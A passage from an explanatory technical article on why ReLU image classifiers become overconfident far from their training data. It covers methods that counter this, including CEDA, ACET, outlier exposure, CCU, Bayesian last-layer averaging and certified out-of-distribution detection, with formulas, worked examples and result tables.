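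A rejection rule based on a confidence threshold also accepts these far-away inputs, because their confidence is above any threshold below 100%. An extra class for "none of these" adds another row to V. Some rays may end in a region where that row has the steepest slope, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Only a change to the architecture removes the problem, such as the specially built extra class in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023).

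Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the theorem in two ways in *Know Your Limits*. First, they showed that scaling a single input feature is enough. This matters for data such as patient records, where a misplaced decimal point can make one laboratory value a hundred times too large. Their version needs a slightly stronger condition, part of which is that V has no zero entries in the last region. On a two-dimensional toy problem, about 6.3% of the points they plotted lay in regions where V had a zero entry.

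Second, they studied methods that estimate uncertainty by combining several networks, or several random versions of one network. Suppose that far from the data, three networks become certain of "cat" and two of "dog". Their average prediction is then 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", and it stays there as the input moves farther away. Ulmer and Cinà proved that the common measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the average prediction and the disagreement between the networks, all settle at fixed values. These values can be cautious if the networks disagree, so the result is weaker than the one for a single network. But the uncertainty still stops growing with distance, and a reliable detector would need it to keep growing.

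*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to using one fixed set of weights. Averaging over many plausible sets of weights keeps the confidence below 100% in two-class problems, but according to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the simple version of this averaging doesn't necessarily bring it down to 50%.

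### A network that does become unsure

Certainty far from the data is not a property of all classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) network places a bump on every training point $x_l$ and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the bumps:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|_2^2}$$

Far from all training points, every bump is close to zero, so all logits are close to zero and all classes get nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{jl}-w_{kl}|$ for any two classes j and k. If

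$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

then the probability of each of the K classes lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

The result follows because each bump is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ at x, so two logits differ by at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The condition on r makes this at most log(1 + Kε). Each probability then lies between $\frac{1}{K(1 + K\varepsilon)}$ and $\frac{1 + K\varepsilon}{K}$, which are both within ε of 1/K.

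With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%. Weights a thousand times larger would increase that distance only to 3.72, because the bumps shrink so quickly. In 2018, Hein and colleagues called obtaining such a guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

### What the theorem means for real images

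Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by an arbitrary number may not produce a valid image. As Hein and colleagues state, the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to inputs restricted to this range. It also doesn't give the value of α at which the network becomes certain. If that value were 1,000,000, the result would hardly matter in practice.

They therefore took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest α of at least 1 at which the network reached 99.9% confidence on each. They then reduced all pixel values above 1 to 1, which makes the result a valid image again, and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%.

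| Network trained on | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after cutting back |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The network becomes certain quite close to the box of valid images, and the construction from the proof nearly always finds a valid image on which the network is overconfident. These images are unusual, however. Scaling a uniform noise image by α = 8.1 pushes about 88% of its pixel values above 1, so clipping them to 1 leaves most of the image at full brightness.

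On ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, however, the evidence suggests that networks become less certain on average. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, roughly the prediction a network would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that is a probability of 10% for each.

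A network may make a cautious prediction on an unfamiliar input because the input's signal shrinks from layer to layer. The weight matrices respond strongly to the few patterns that are common in the training data, and an unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns. As the signal shrinks, the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. In experiments, these constants alone gave nearly the same cautious prediction.

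The two results are compatible. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, whereas the theorem needs inputs of unlimited length. A trend in averages also allows cases of high confidence, such as the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, which averaged 80.0% confidence on house numbers. The theorem doesn't explain that figure, since the house numbers lie in the same box as the training images. Kang and colleagues also list adversarial inputs as an exception to the trend.

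They also tested a form of rejection that does respond to unfamiliar images. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing at random among ten classes gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. A network that falls back on its average prediction therefore predicts −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. As they added more noise to CIFAR-10 images, the network abstained more often, while a standard classifier in the same task never did. This works only where the signal shrinks, so it doesn't protect against the inputs in the theorem.

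Many newer networks contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides them by their spread. Dividing by the spread isn't piecewise affine, so the theorem doesn't cover these networks. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. They showed that without layer normalisation there is always some training set for which the average output over random starting weights grows without limit, while a single such layer keeps that average bounded for every training set and every input.

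Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly in their tests on one-dimensional data. The standard network continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the networks with layer normalisation levelled off. A network with bounded outputs can still be highly confident, since a logit gap of 7 in a two-class problem gives more than 99.9% confidence. The proof also depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data equally well.

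The theorem is thus most relevant to ReLU networks whose inputs, such as measurements and sensor readings, have no natural limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) still attributes confident errors on unfamiliar inputs to the endless outer regions.

### CEDA and ACET: training for low confidence on noise

Since images stay inside the box, a developer can try to train a network to be unsure about the parts of the box that contain no real images. Hein and colleagues first did this with confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), which mixes noise images into the training and minimises

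$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{k}\,\log p_k(Z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training images x with their correct classes y. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on a noise image Z. With ten classes, it ranges from 0 at 100% confidence to −2.30 when every class has 10% confidence. The constant λ was 1, so half of each training batch consisted of noise.

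They made half the noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing random pixel values. They then blurred each image and stretched its contrast to the full range. Blurring creates some larger patches of similar colour, which makes the noise a little more like a photograph.

CEDA trains only on the noise images it happens to draw, and the box contains far too many others. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore looks for the worst point near each one:

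$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k}\,\log p_k(u)\right]$$

This is adversarial training in which the attack starts from noise images and targets the network's confidence. PGD finds u with 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach the limit of ε = 0.3. That limit is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. It does little harm here because the altered images, known as adversarial noise, still looked like noise and had no visible resemblance to digits or objects.

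The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. For the test, Hein and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps instead of 40. All three networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence by itself, so the normally trained network was a fairly strong baseline.

| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
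| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

After CEDA training, the network had the lowest possible confidence on noise images, but a small search around each one found images on which its confidence was nearly 100%. The AUROC on this adversarial noise was 3.2% for CEDA, 3.5% for the normal network and 99.9% for ACET. Neither method increased the test error, which was 8.87% for both normal training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

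On photographs, the gain depends on what they show. Both methods greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, but neither changed it on CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. This is probably because a network can tell blurred noise from photographs without learning which objects belong to its task. The pattern was similar for digits. ACET lowered the MNIST network's highest confidence on greyscale CIFAR-10 images from 99.60% to 40.41%, but its average confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some of the remaining confidence on letters is justified, since an "o" can look exactly like a 0.

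The low confidence on adversarial noise was measured with the PGD attack, not proven, so a better attack might raise it. On CIFAR-100, PGD either drove a network's confidence to 100% or failed to raise it at all. This could be a sign of gradient masking, in which case PGD may have missed points of high confidence.

ACET also made the network somewhat less confident about adversarial examples, which it had never seen in training. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on them fell from 100% to 63.3%, but with an AUROC of 51.2%, using confidence to detect them is still barely better than chance. The conference supplement to Hein and colleagues' paper describes only a very small change on CIFAR-10, which makes the benefit doubtful.

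The ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem still holds for them. In the scaling experiment, the median α rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The MNIST value is too large to have any practical meaning. After the pixel values were clipped back to the box, the share of overconfident predictions fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but half of the overconfident predictions on SVHN remained.

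### Outlier exposure: photographs instead of noise

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had nearly the same idea as CEDA at about the same time but used real images. For CIFAR networks, their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, from which they removed all CIFAR images. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

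where x′ is an outlier and λ is 0.5. CEDA's second term pushes down only the largest probability, while this one averages over all classes, but both are smallest when all classes have the same probability.

They trained a finished CIFAR-10 network for ten more passes through the data. Its average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and its test error hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 images, where CEDA and ACET had brought no improvement, the AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. At a threshold that flags 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged by mistake fell from 43.5% to 28.0%.

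The choice of outliers mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and recognised new kinds of outliers no better than before. Variety mattered more than quantity, since just 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection, while the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were too narrow a set of outliers for a CIFAR-100 network and hardly helped. Even with the web images, that network's AUROC for recognising CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Adding an extra class for outliers worked less well than training the network to give them equal probabilities for every class.

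Meinke and Hein later compared the methods on equal terms. They gave ACET the same web images as starting points instead of noise. They also ran a much stronger attack, PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts, around each of 200 images of uniform noise. The attack searched within regions where their own new classifier provably has low confidence, and they checked that these regions contain no training or test images. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks. The second row is the detector of Liang and colleagues, and the ensemble averages five networks.

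| Method | Adversarial noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.0% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 91.9% |
| Rescaled logits, altered input | 0.0% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.0% | 90.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| ACET | 99.9% | 93.7% | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.0% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Outlier exposure was clearly best on ordinary photographs but failed on adversarial noise, where nearly every altered noise image received higher confidence than nearly every real CIFAR-10 image. Its AUROC on unaltered uniform noise was 98.8%, so a standard test would not have revealed this weakness. ACET withstood the attack on CIFAR-10, although the attack succeeded on 3.0% of the noise images for SVHN and 3.5% for CIFAR-100.

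ACET did slightly worse than normal training on all three sets of photographs, even though it now trained on photographs too. One possible reason is its large search region. Hein and colleagues had warned that the worst point near an outlier could be a genuine image of the task if the two kinds of images overlap. This almost never happens when the search starts from noise. When it starts from web photographs and can change every pixel value by up to 0.3, it may come close enough to genuine images of cats and ships that the network learns to be less certain about those too.

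## Classifiers whose confidence provably falls with distance

Outlier exposure and ACET change how a network is trained but not its architecture, so the ReLU theorem still applies, and confidence approaches 100% far enough from the data. Meinke and Hein changed the architecture in their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), presented at ICLR 2020. CCU keeps an ordinary ReLU network but lowers its confidence on inputs that don't resemble the task's data. They proved that with K classes, every class probability approaches 1/K as the input moves away from the training images, a guarantee no earlier method had given for neural networks.

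### Mixing the prediction with a uniform one

CCU estimates two probability densities for an input x. The first, $p_{in}(x)$, is high where images of the task are common. The second, $p_{out}(x)$, is high where other images are common. If $q_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of class y, the final probability is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{in}(x)\,q_y(x)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)+\lambda\,p_{out}(x)}$$

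where λ is the assumed ratio of other images to task images. Meinke and Hein set it to 1.

Suppose there are ten classes and the network is 100% certain of one of them. If the first density is 100 times the second, the final confidence is (100 + 0.1)/101, or 99.1%. If the densities are equal, it is 55%. If the first density is 0.01 times the second, it is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.01, or 10.9%, however large the logits are. The mixing never changes the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same.

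Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, gave a further justification for this kind of mixture. They assumed that the training data contain no information about the correct labels outside the task, and looked for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. With two classes, a 90% prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 if it is wrong, while a 50% prediction has a loss of 0.69 either way. The uniform prediction therefore has the smallest worst-case loss outside the task, and the best overall prediction mixes it with the prediction for inputs within the task, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the task. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. For example, it is sensible for a network trained only on ordinary trucks to lean towards "truck" when shown a pickup truck.

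The quality of the mixture depends on how well it estimates the two densities. Powerful generative models can assign high densities to images far from their training data, and nobody had a way to control this. Meinke and Hein therefore used Gaussian mixtures, which are much cruder but easy to analyse.

### Why the second set of Gaussians is wider

Each density is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps:

$$p_{in}(x)=\sum_{j} a_j\,e^{-d(x,\mu_j)^2/(2\sigma_j^2)},\qquad p_{out}(x)=\sum_{l} b_l\,e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2/(2\theta_l^2)}$$

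The μ's and ν's are the centres, the σ's and θ's the widths, and the a's and b's the weights. The distance d counts differences more heavily in directions where the training images vary little. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so pixel-by-pixel noise counts as a large difference and a change in overall brightness as a small one.

Training fits the network and both mixtures together. The loss applies the two terms of outlier exposure to the final probabilities and adds two terms that fit the densities. The other images come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. After every step, the training code makes each θ at least twice the largest σ.

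In a one-dimensional example of this rule, one task Gaussian has width 1 and one other Gaussian has width 2, both centred at 0. The ratio of the first density to the second is $2e^{-3x^2/8}$. For a network that assigns probability 1 to one of ten classes, the final confidence is 70% at x = 0, 38% at x = 2 and 10.4% at x = 4. Both densities shrink with distance, but the narrower one shrinks much faster, so the final confidence approaches the uniform value of 10%.

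If the wider Gaussian is centred at 10 instead, an input moving left from 0 gets farther from both centres. The density ratio first rises, returns to its starting value at about x = −6.7, and then falls towards zero. With equal widths, the ratio would keep rising in that direction, and the network would stay certain.

### The distance theorem and the bound for a ball

The theorem specifies a distance that is large enough. For a point x, let μ and σ belong to the task Gaussian whose centre is nearest relative to its width, let ν, θ and b belong to the Gaussian that contributes most to $p_{out}(x)$, and let $x_*$ be the nearest training image. Also let A be the sum of all the task weights $a_j$ and Δ = θ²/σ² − 1. If every θ is larger than every σ and

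$$d(x,x_*)\ \ge\ d(x_*,\mu)+d(\mu,\nu)\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right)+\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{2\log\frac{(K-1)\,A}{\varepsilon\lambda\,b}}$$

then no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K. The proof first shows that no class probability can exceed 1/K by more than a factor of $1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)}$. It then uses the triangle inequality to find where the density ratio is small enough.

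The published formula omits the factor of 2 under the last root, although the proof produces it. In the example with both centres and a training point at 0, the published formula gives a distance of 2.63 for a confidence of at most 11%, but the confidence at that distance is still 22%. With the factor included, the distance is 3.72 and the confidence is 11.0%. The correction changes the required distance but not the limit of 1/K.

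A second result covers every point within a distance R of some point $x_0$:

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p(y\mid x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+K\rho/\lambda}{1+\rho/\lambda}$$

Here ρ is an upper limit on the density ratio in the ball. CCU computes it by treating $x_0$ as if it were closer to every task centre by R and farther from every other centre by R. In the one-dimensional example, the ball of radius 1 around x = 6 has a bound of 10.3%. For radius 2, the bound rises to 70%, although the highest confidence in that ball is only 10.4%. The bound is loose because no real point can be closer to one centre and farther from the other when the two centres coincide.

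### Attacks on noise images

Meinke and Hein used this bound to choose regions around 200 noise images for their PGD attack. Each region is the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum possible confidence, or below 11% for ten classes. An attack counted as successful if the network's confidence on the altered noise exceeded its median confidence on the test images of its own task. The table gives the success rates in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

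| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACET, trained around web images | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| ACET, trained around noise | 0 | 0 | 95.5 | 64.5 | 96.5 |
| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

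CCU's own certificate defined the balls, so its zeros follow from the proof, and the experiment is more informative about the other methods. ACET trained around noise did far worse than ACET trained around web images, even though the attack starts from noise. Meinke and Hein point out that the noise version's training searched for high-confidence points under the l-infinity distance, in a region that overlaps little with the balls in the test. Its low confidence therefore didn't extend far beyond the region it had trained on.

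The balls are so large that some of the altered images look quite different from the original noise. On CIFAR-10, the threshold of 11% doesn't perfectly separate noise from real images, because 5.3% of the real test images also received a confidence below it. If CCU's confidence reached 11% in every ball, its AUROC would be 94.7%. The attack didn't come close to this worst case, and the measured AUROC was 100%.

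### Ordinary unfamiliar images

On unaltered images, CCU is about as good as outlier exposure. These are AUROC values in percent:

| Task | Unfamiliar images | Normal training | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
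| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred noise | 73.4 | 86.9 | 94.6 |

CCU's clearest gain is on noise, while outlier exposure is slightly better on the images most similar to those in the task. This fits CCU's design, because its two hundred round Gaussians can separate noise from photographs but not a leopard from a cat. On photographs, CCU therefore relies mostly on its network, which it trains in much the same way as outlier exposure does.

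Meinke and Hein's classifier had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for normal training, and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3%. Their claim of no loss of accuracy is nearly true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

### Averaging over the last layer's weights

CCU needs a collection of other images and a new training run. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* describes a method for networks that are already trained. Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and their Tübingen colleague Philipp Hennig presented the paper at the ICML conference in 2020. The method replaces the single set of weights in the last layer with a Gaussian distribution over possible sets and averages the resulting predictions.

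The distribution's mean is the trained weights. Its covariance comes from a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. The distribution is wide in directions where the loss hardly rises, because the data do little to determine the weights there.

With two classes, the network needs only one logit. Its value is now uncertain, with a mean m and a variance v, and the averaged probability is approximately

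$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

The averaging never changes the sign of z, so under this approximation the decision stays the same. Now multiply the input by a growing number α. In the last affine region, the features that reach the final layer grow in proportion to α. The mean m therefore grows like α and the variance v like α². Since the formula takes the square root of v, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, and z levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that in the limit

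$$|z|\ \le\ \frac{\|\bar w\|}{s\,\sqrt{\pi/8}}$$

where $\bar w$ is the vector of trained weights and s is the standard deviation of the weights in the direction in which it is smallest. The confidence thus stays below a fixed value under 100%, but nothing forces that value down to 50%.

With a single feature equal to α and a trained weight of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the confidence levels off at about 96% as α grows. Raising the standard deviation to 4 lowers this limit to 69%, but also lowers the confidence at α = 1 from 84% to 68%. In real networks, a wider weight distribution also reduces confidence on the task's own images. To balance the two effects, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the width on both real images and noise.

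They tested the method on pairs of easily confused classes, using noise images multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the minimum. It also fell from 96.3% to 76.4% on the real test images. The proof covers only two classes, and the results on the full datasets were mixed. This table gives the average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000:

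| Task | Trained weights only | Gaussian over the last layer | Gaussian over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods do well far from the data, but on MNIST the last-layer version had an AUROC of 9.6%, far below chance. But it is much faster than the version that covers all layers, taking 1.7 seconds instead of 151 to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set. The ordinary network took 1.2 seconds.

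### Infinitely many ReLU features

The confidence falls all the way down only if the variance grows faster than α². The same three researchers achieved this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding a zero-mean random function to each logit.

They built this function from ReLU units that switch on at different points c along each input axis. With a random weight, a unit that switches on at c contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)² at a point x beyond it. A finite number of units gives quadratic growth once the last one is on. But if infinitely many units are spread evenly along the axis, new ones keep switching on as x grows, and the total variance is proportional to

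$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{x^3}{3}$$

Now m still grows like α, but the square root of the variance grows like $\alpha^{1.5}$, so z shrinks towards zero. Adding a variance of α³/3 to the single-feature example, with a standard deviation of 1, gives these confidences:

| α | Trained weight only | Gaussian over the weight | With infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
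| 10 | 100.0% | 95.9% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 63.3% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 96.1% | 54.4% |

For any number of classes K, the limit is 1/K. The proof approximates the network as linear and uses an approximate formula for the averaged softmax, like the one above. When experiments used random samples instead of that formula, confidence on brightened test images still fell to the minimum at fairly small values of α.

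The sum of the infinitely many units has a simple closed form, so the units don't have to be computed individually. The method can also be added after training. If the data are centred at the origin, the method adds almost no variance there, so predictions for ordinary images hardly change.

For the same reason, the basic version helps little with unfamiliar images near the training data. The researchers therefore also added the random function to the network's hidden layers, where two images with similar pixels can be far apart. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR over five sets of unfamiliar images from 29.8% to 24.2%, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary network. This result required tuning the extension on noise images, which made its confidence on the task's own images slightly less accurate. Without the noise images, the FPR was 29.6%.

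### No guarantee close to the training data

Both approaches prove guarantees for inputs far from the training data, but most unfamiliar images a camera records are not that far away. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, give an example with networks trained on CIFAR-10. They altered a photograph of a chimpanzee by at most 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, to raise the confidence of a network trained with outlier exposure. CCU also became overconfident on the altered photograph.

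Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, explain that Gaussian mixtures are too weak for complex image tasks, so CCU's certificate is of no use near the data, and that the Bayesian results come without any guarantee against an attacker. The infinite-feature extension also has only one adjustable scale per layer, so it can't make the variance high on an unfamiliar image and low on a training image right next to it. A guarantee for unfamiliar images this close to the data requires a different kind of proof, which bounds the network's output in a small region around each image.

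### Later distance-aware networks

Many later methods try to measure distance more meaningfully than by comparing pixels. Liu and colleagues call a network distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the training data. An ordinary network isn't, because its confidence depends on the distance to the decision boundary. Their method, SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data in the network's internal feature space.

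This works only if images that are far apart also have features that are far apart. SNGP therefore restricts each block of the network. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input, and if g changes by at most a fraction c of any change in its input, L blocks satisfy

$$(1-c)^L\,d(x,x')\ \le\ \|h(x)-h(x')\|\ \le\ (1+c)^L\,d(x,x')$$

where h(x) is the final feature vector. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance may shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58, so the guarantee is weak. It also assumes that the feature space has as many dimensions as the input. Real classifiers compress images, and Liu and colleagues say that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable. SNGP settles for approximate preservation and gives no bound on confidence like CCU's.

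Researchers continue to use this approach. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a similar restriction to a different type of model. With CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, the model reached an area under the precision–recall curve (a measure related to AUROC) of 90.6%, compared with 81.0% for an ordinary network, with almost the same accuracy. *ContraMap* (2026), a method for robots that map their surroundings, uses an extra class for uncertainty. The probability of this class provably rises with distance in a simplified mixture model similar to CCU's, if the density of the training data falls with distance.

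A guarantee in the input space can also fail away from the training data. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, examined DAREK, a method for networks that process each input coordinate separately. DAREK selects some training points as reference points, and part of its error bound drops to zero wherever each coordinate matches that of some reference point. With reference points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), this part is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there may be no data. With m reference points in n dimensions, there can be $m^n$ such places, only m of which are reference points.

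Ataei and colleagues added a term that grows with the distance to the nearest real reference point. They checked at random test points whether uncertainty rose in the direction away from that reference point. It did at about 85% of the points without the term and at 98–99% with it, on a two-dimensional problem and on face data with 100 dimensions.

Even a perfect measure of distance wouldn't always identify the inputs a model can't handle. *Exactness at Inference* describes a test with a periodic function, where the training data and the repeating pattern together determine the answers to about 56% of the distant queries. These queries were farther from the training data on average than the other distant queries (1.16 compared with 0.82), so a detector based on distance would mostly reject queries that have a determined answer.

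## Guaranteed low confidence on manipulated unfamiliar images

A detector that rejects an unfamiliar photograph may accept it after a change too small to notice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, measured this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network accepted 3.66% of unfamiliar images. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it accepted 99.94% of them.

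The attacker in this section alters only unfamiliar images and tries to raise the network's confidence. Meinke and colleagues leave the task's own images unaltered because making a network robust around those usually lowers its accuracy. They also argue that some small changes make a task image so atypical that a detector should reject it.

### The worst-case AUROC and its two bounds

The ordinary AUROC compares the confidence on a random task image x with the confidence on a random OOD image z. The worst-case AUROC uses the highest confidence anywhere in the allowed set around z:

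$$P\left(\mathrm{conf}(x) > \max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{conf}(u)\right)$$

Nobody can compute that maximum confidence exactly for a realistic network, so researchers bound it from below and above. An attack finds an altered image whose confidence is at most the maximum, so the resulting adversarial AUROC is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. A certificate gives a value that the confidence can't exceed, so the guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound.

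Suppose a network's confidence on four task images is 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%, and its confidence on an OOD image is 20%. The ordinary AUROC is 100%. If an attack raises the confidence on the OOD image to 50%, the adversarial AUROC is 75%. If a certificate proves that this confidence can't exceed 70%, the guaranteed AUROC is 50%. The worst-case AUROC is then 50% or 75%, depending on whether a better attack can raise the confidence to 60%.

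A guaranteed AUROC of zero means that the certificate can't rule out a confidence as high as on the task images, but attacks may still fail to produce one.

The adversarial AUROC can also come out too high, because every unit in a layer may be off around an unfamiliar image, which makes the gradient exactly zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran APGD for 500 steps with five restarts, and also tried altered images made to attack other networks. Without these transfer attacks, they would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some networks, and they warn that some of their adversarial AUROCs may still be too high.

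### Passing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a certificate by replacing each number in the network with an interval. Take an image with a single pixel of value 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, so the attacker can choose any value t from 0.4 to 0.6. The first layer has two units:

- The first unit outputs max(0, t − 0.5). Before the ReLU, the value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the output lies between 0 and 0.1.
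- The second unit outputs max(0, 0.7 − t). Its highest output comes from the lowest t, because t has a negative weight. The output lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

If the next layer adds the two outputs, IBP gives a range from 0.1 to 0.4. The true range is 0.2 to 0.3. To reach 0.4, t would have to be 0.6 for the first unit and 0.4 for the second. IBP's bounds are always valid, but they can be loose because it does not account for both units having the same pixel as input.

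For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the upper and lower bounds are

$$\overline{h}=\max(0,\;W_+\overline{x}+W_-\underline{x}+b),\qquad \underline{h}=\max(0,\;W_+\underline{x}+W_-\overline{x}+b)$$

where $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. The computation is about as simple as an ordinary prediction, and a developer can train the network to make the bounds small. But the looseness tends to build up from layer to layer, so the method works best with shallow networks.

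### GOOD: training a classifier on its own upper bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues presented GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, at NeurIPS 2020. It trains with an upper bound on the network's confidence that covers every altered image, whereas ACET trains on the worst altered image that an attack finds.

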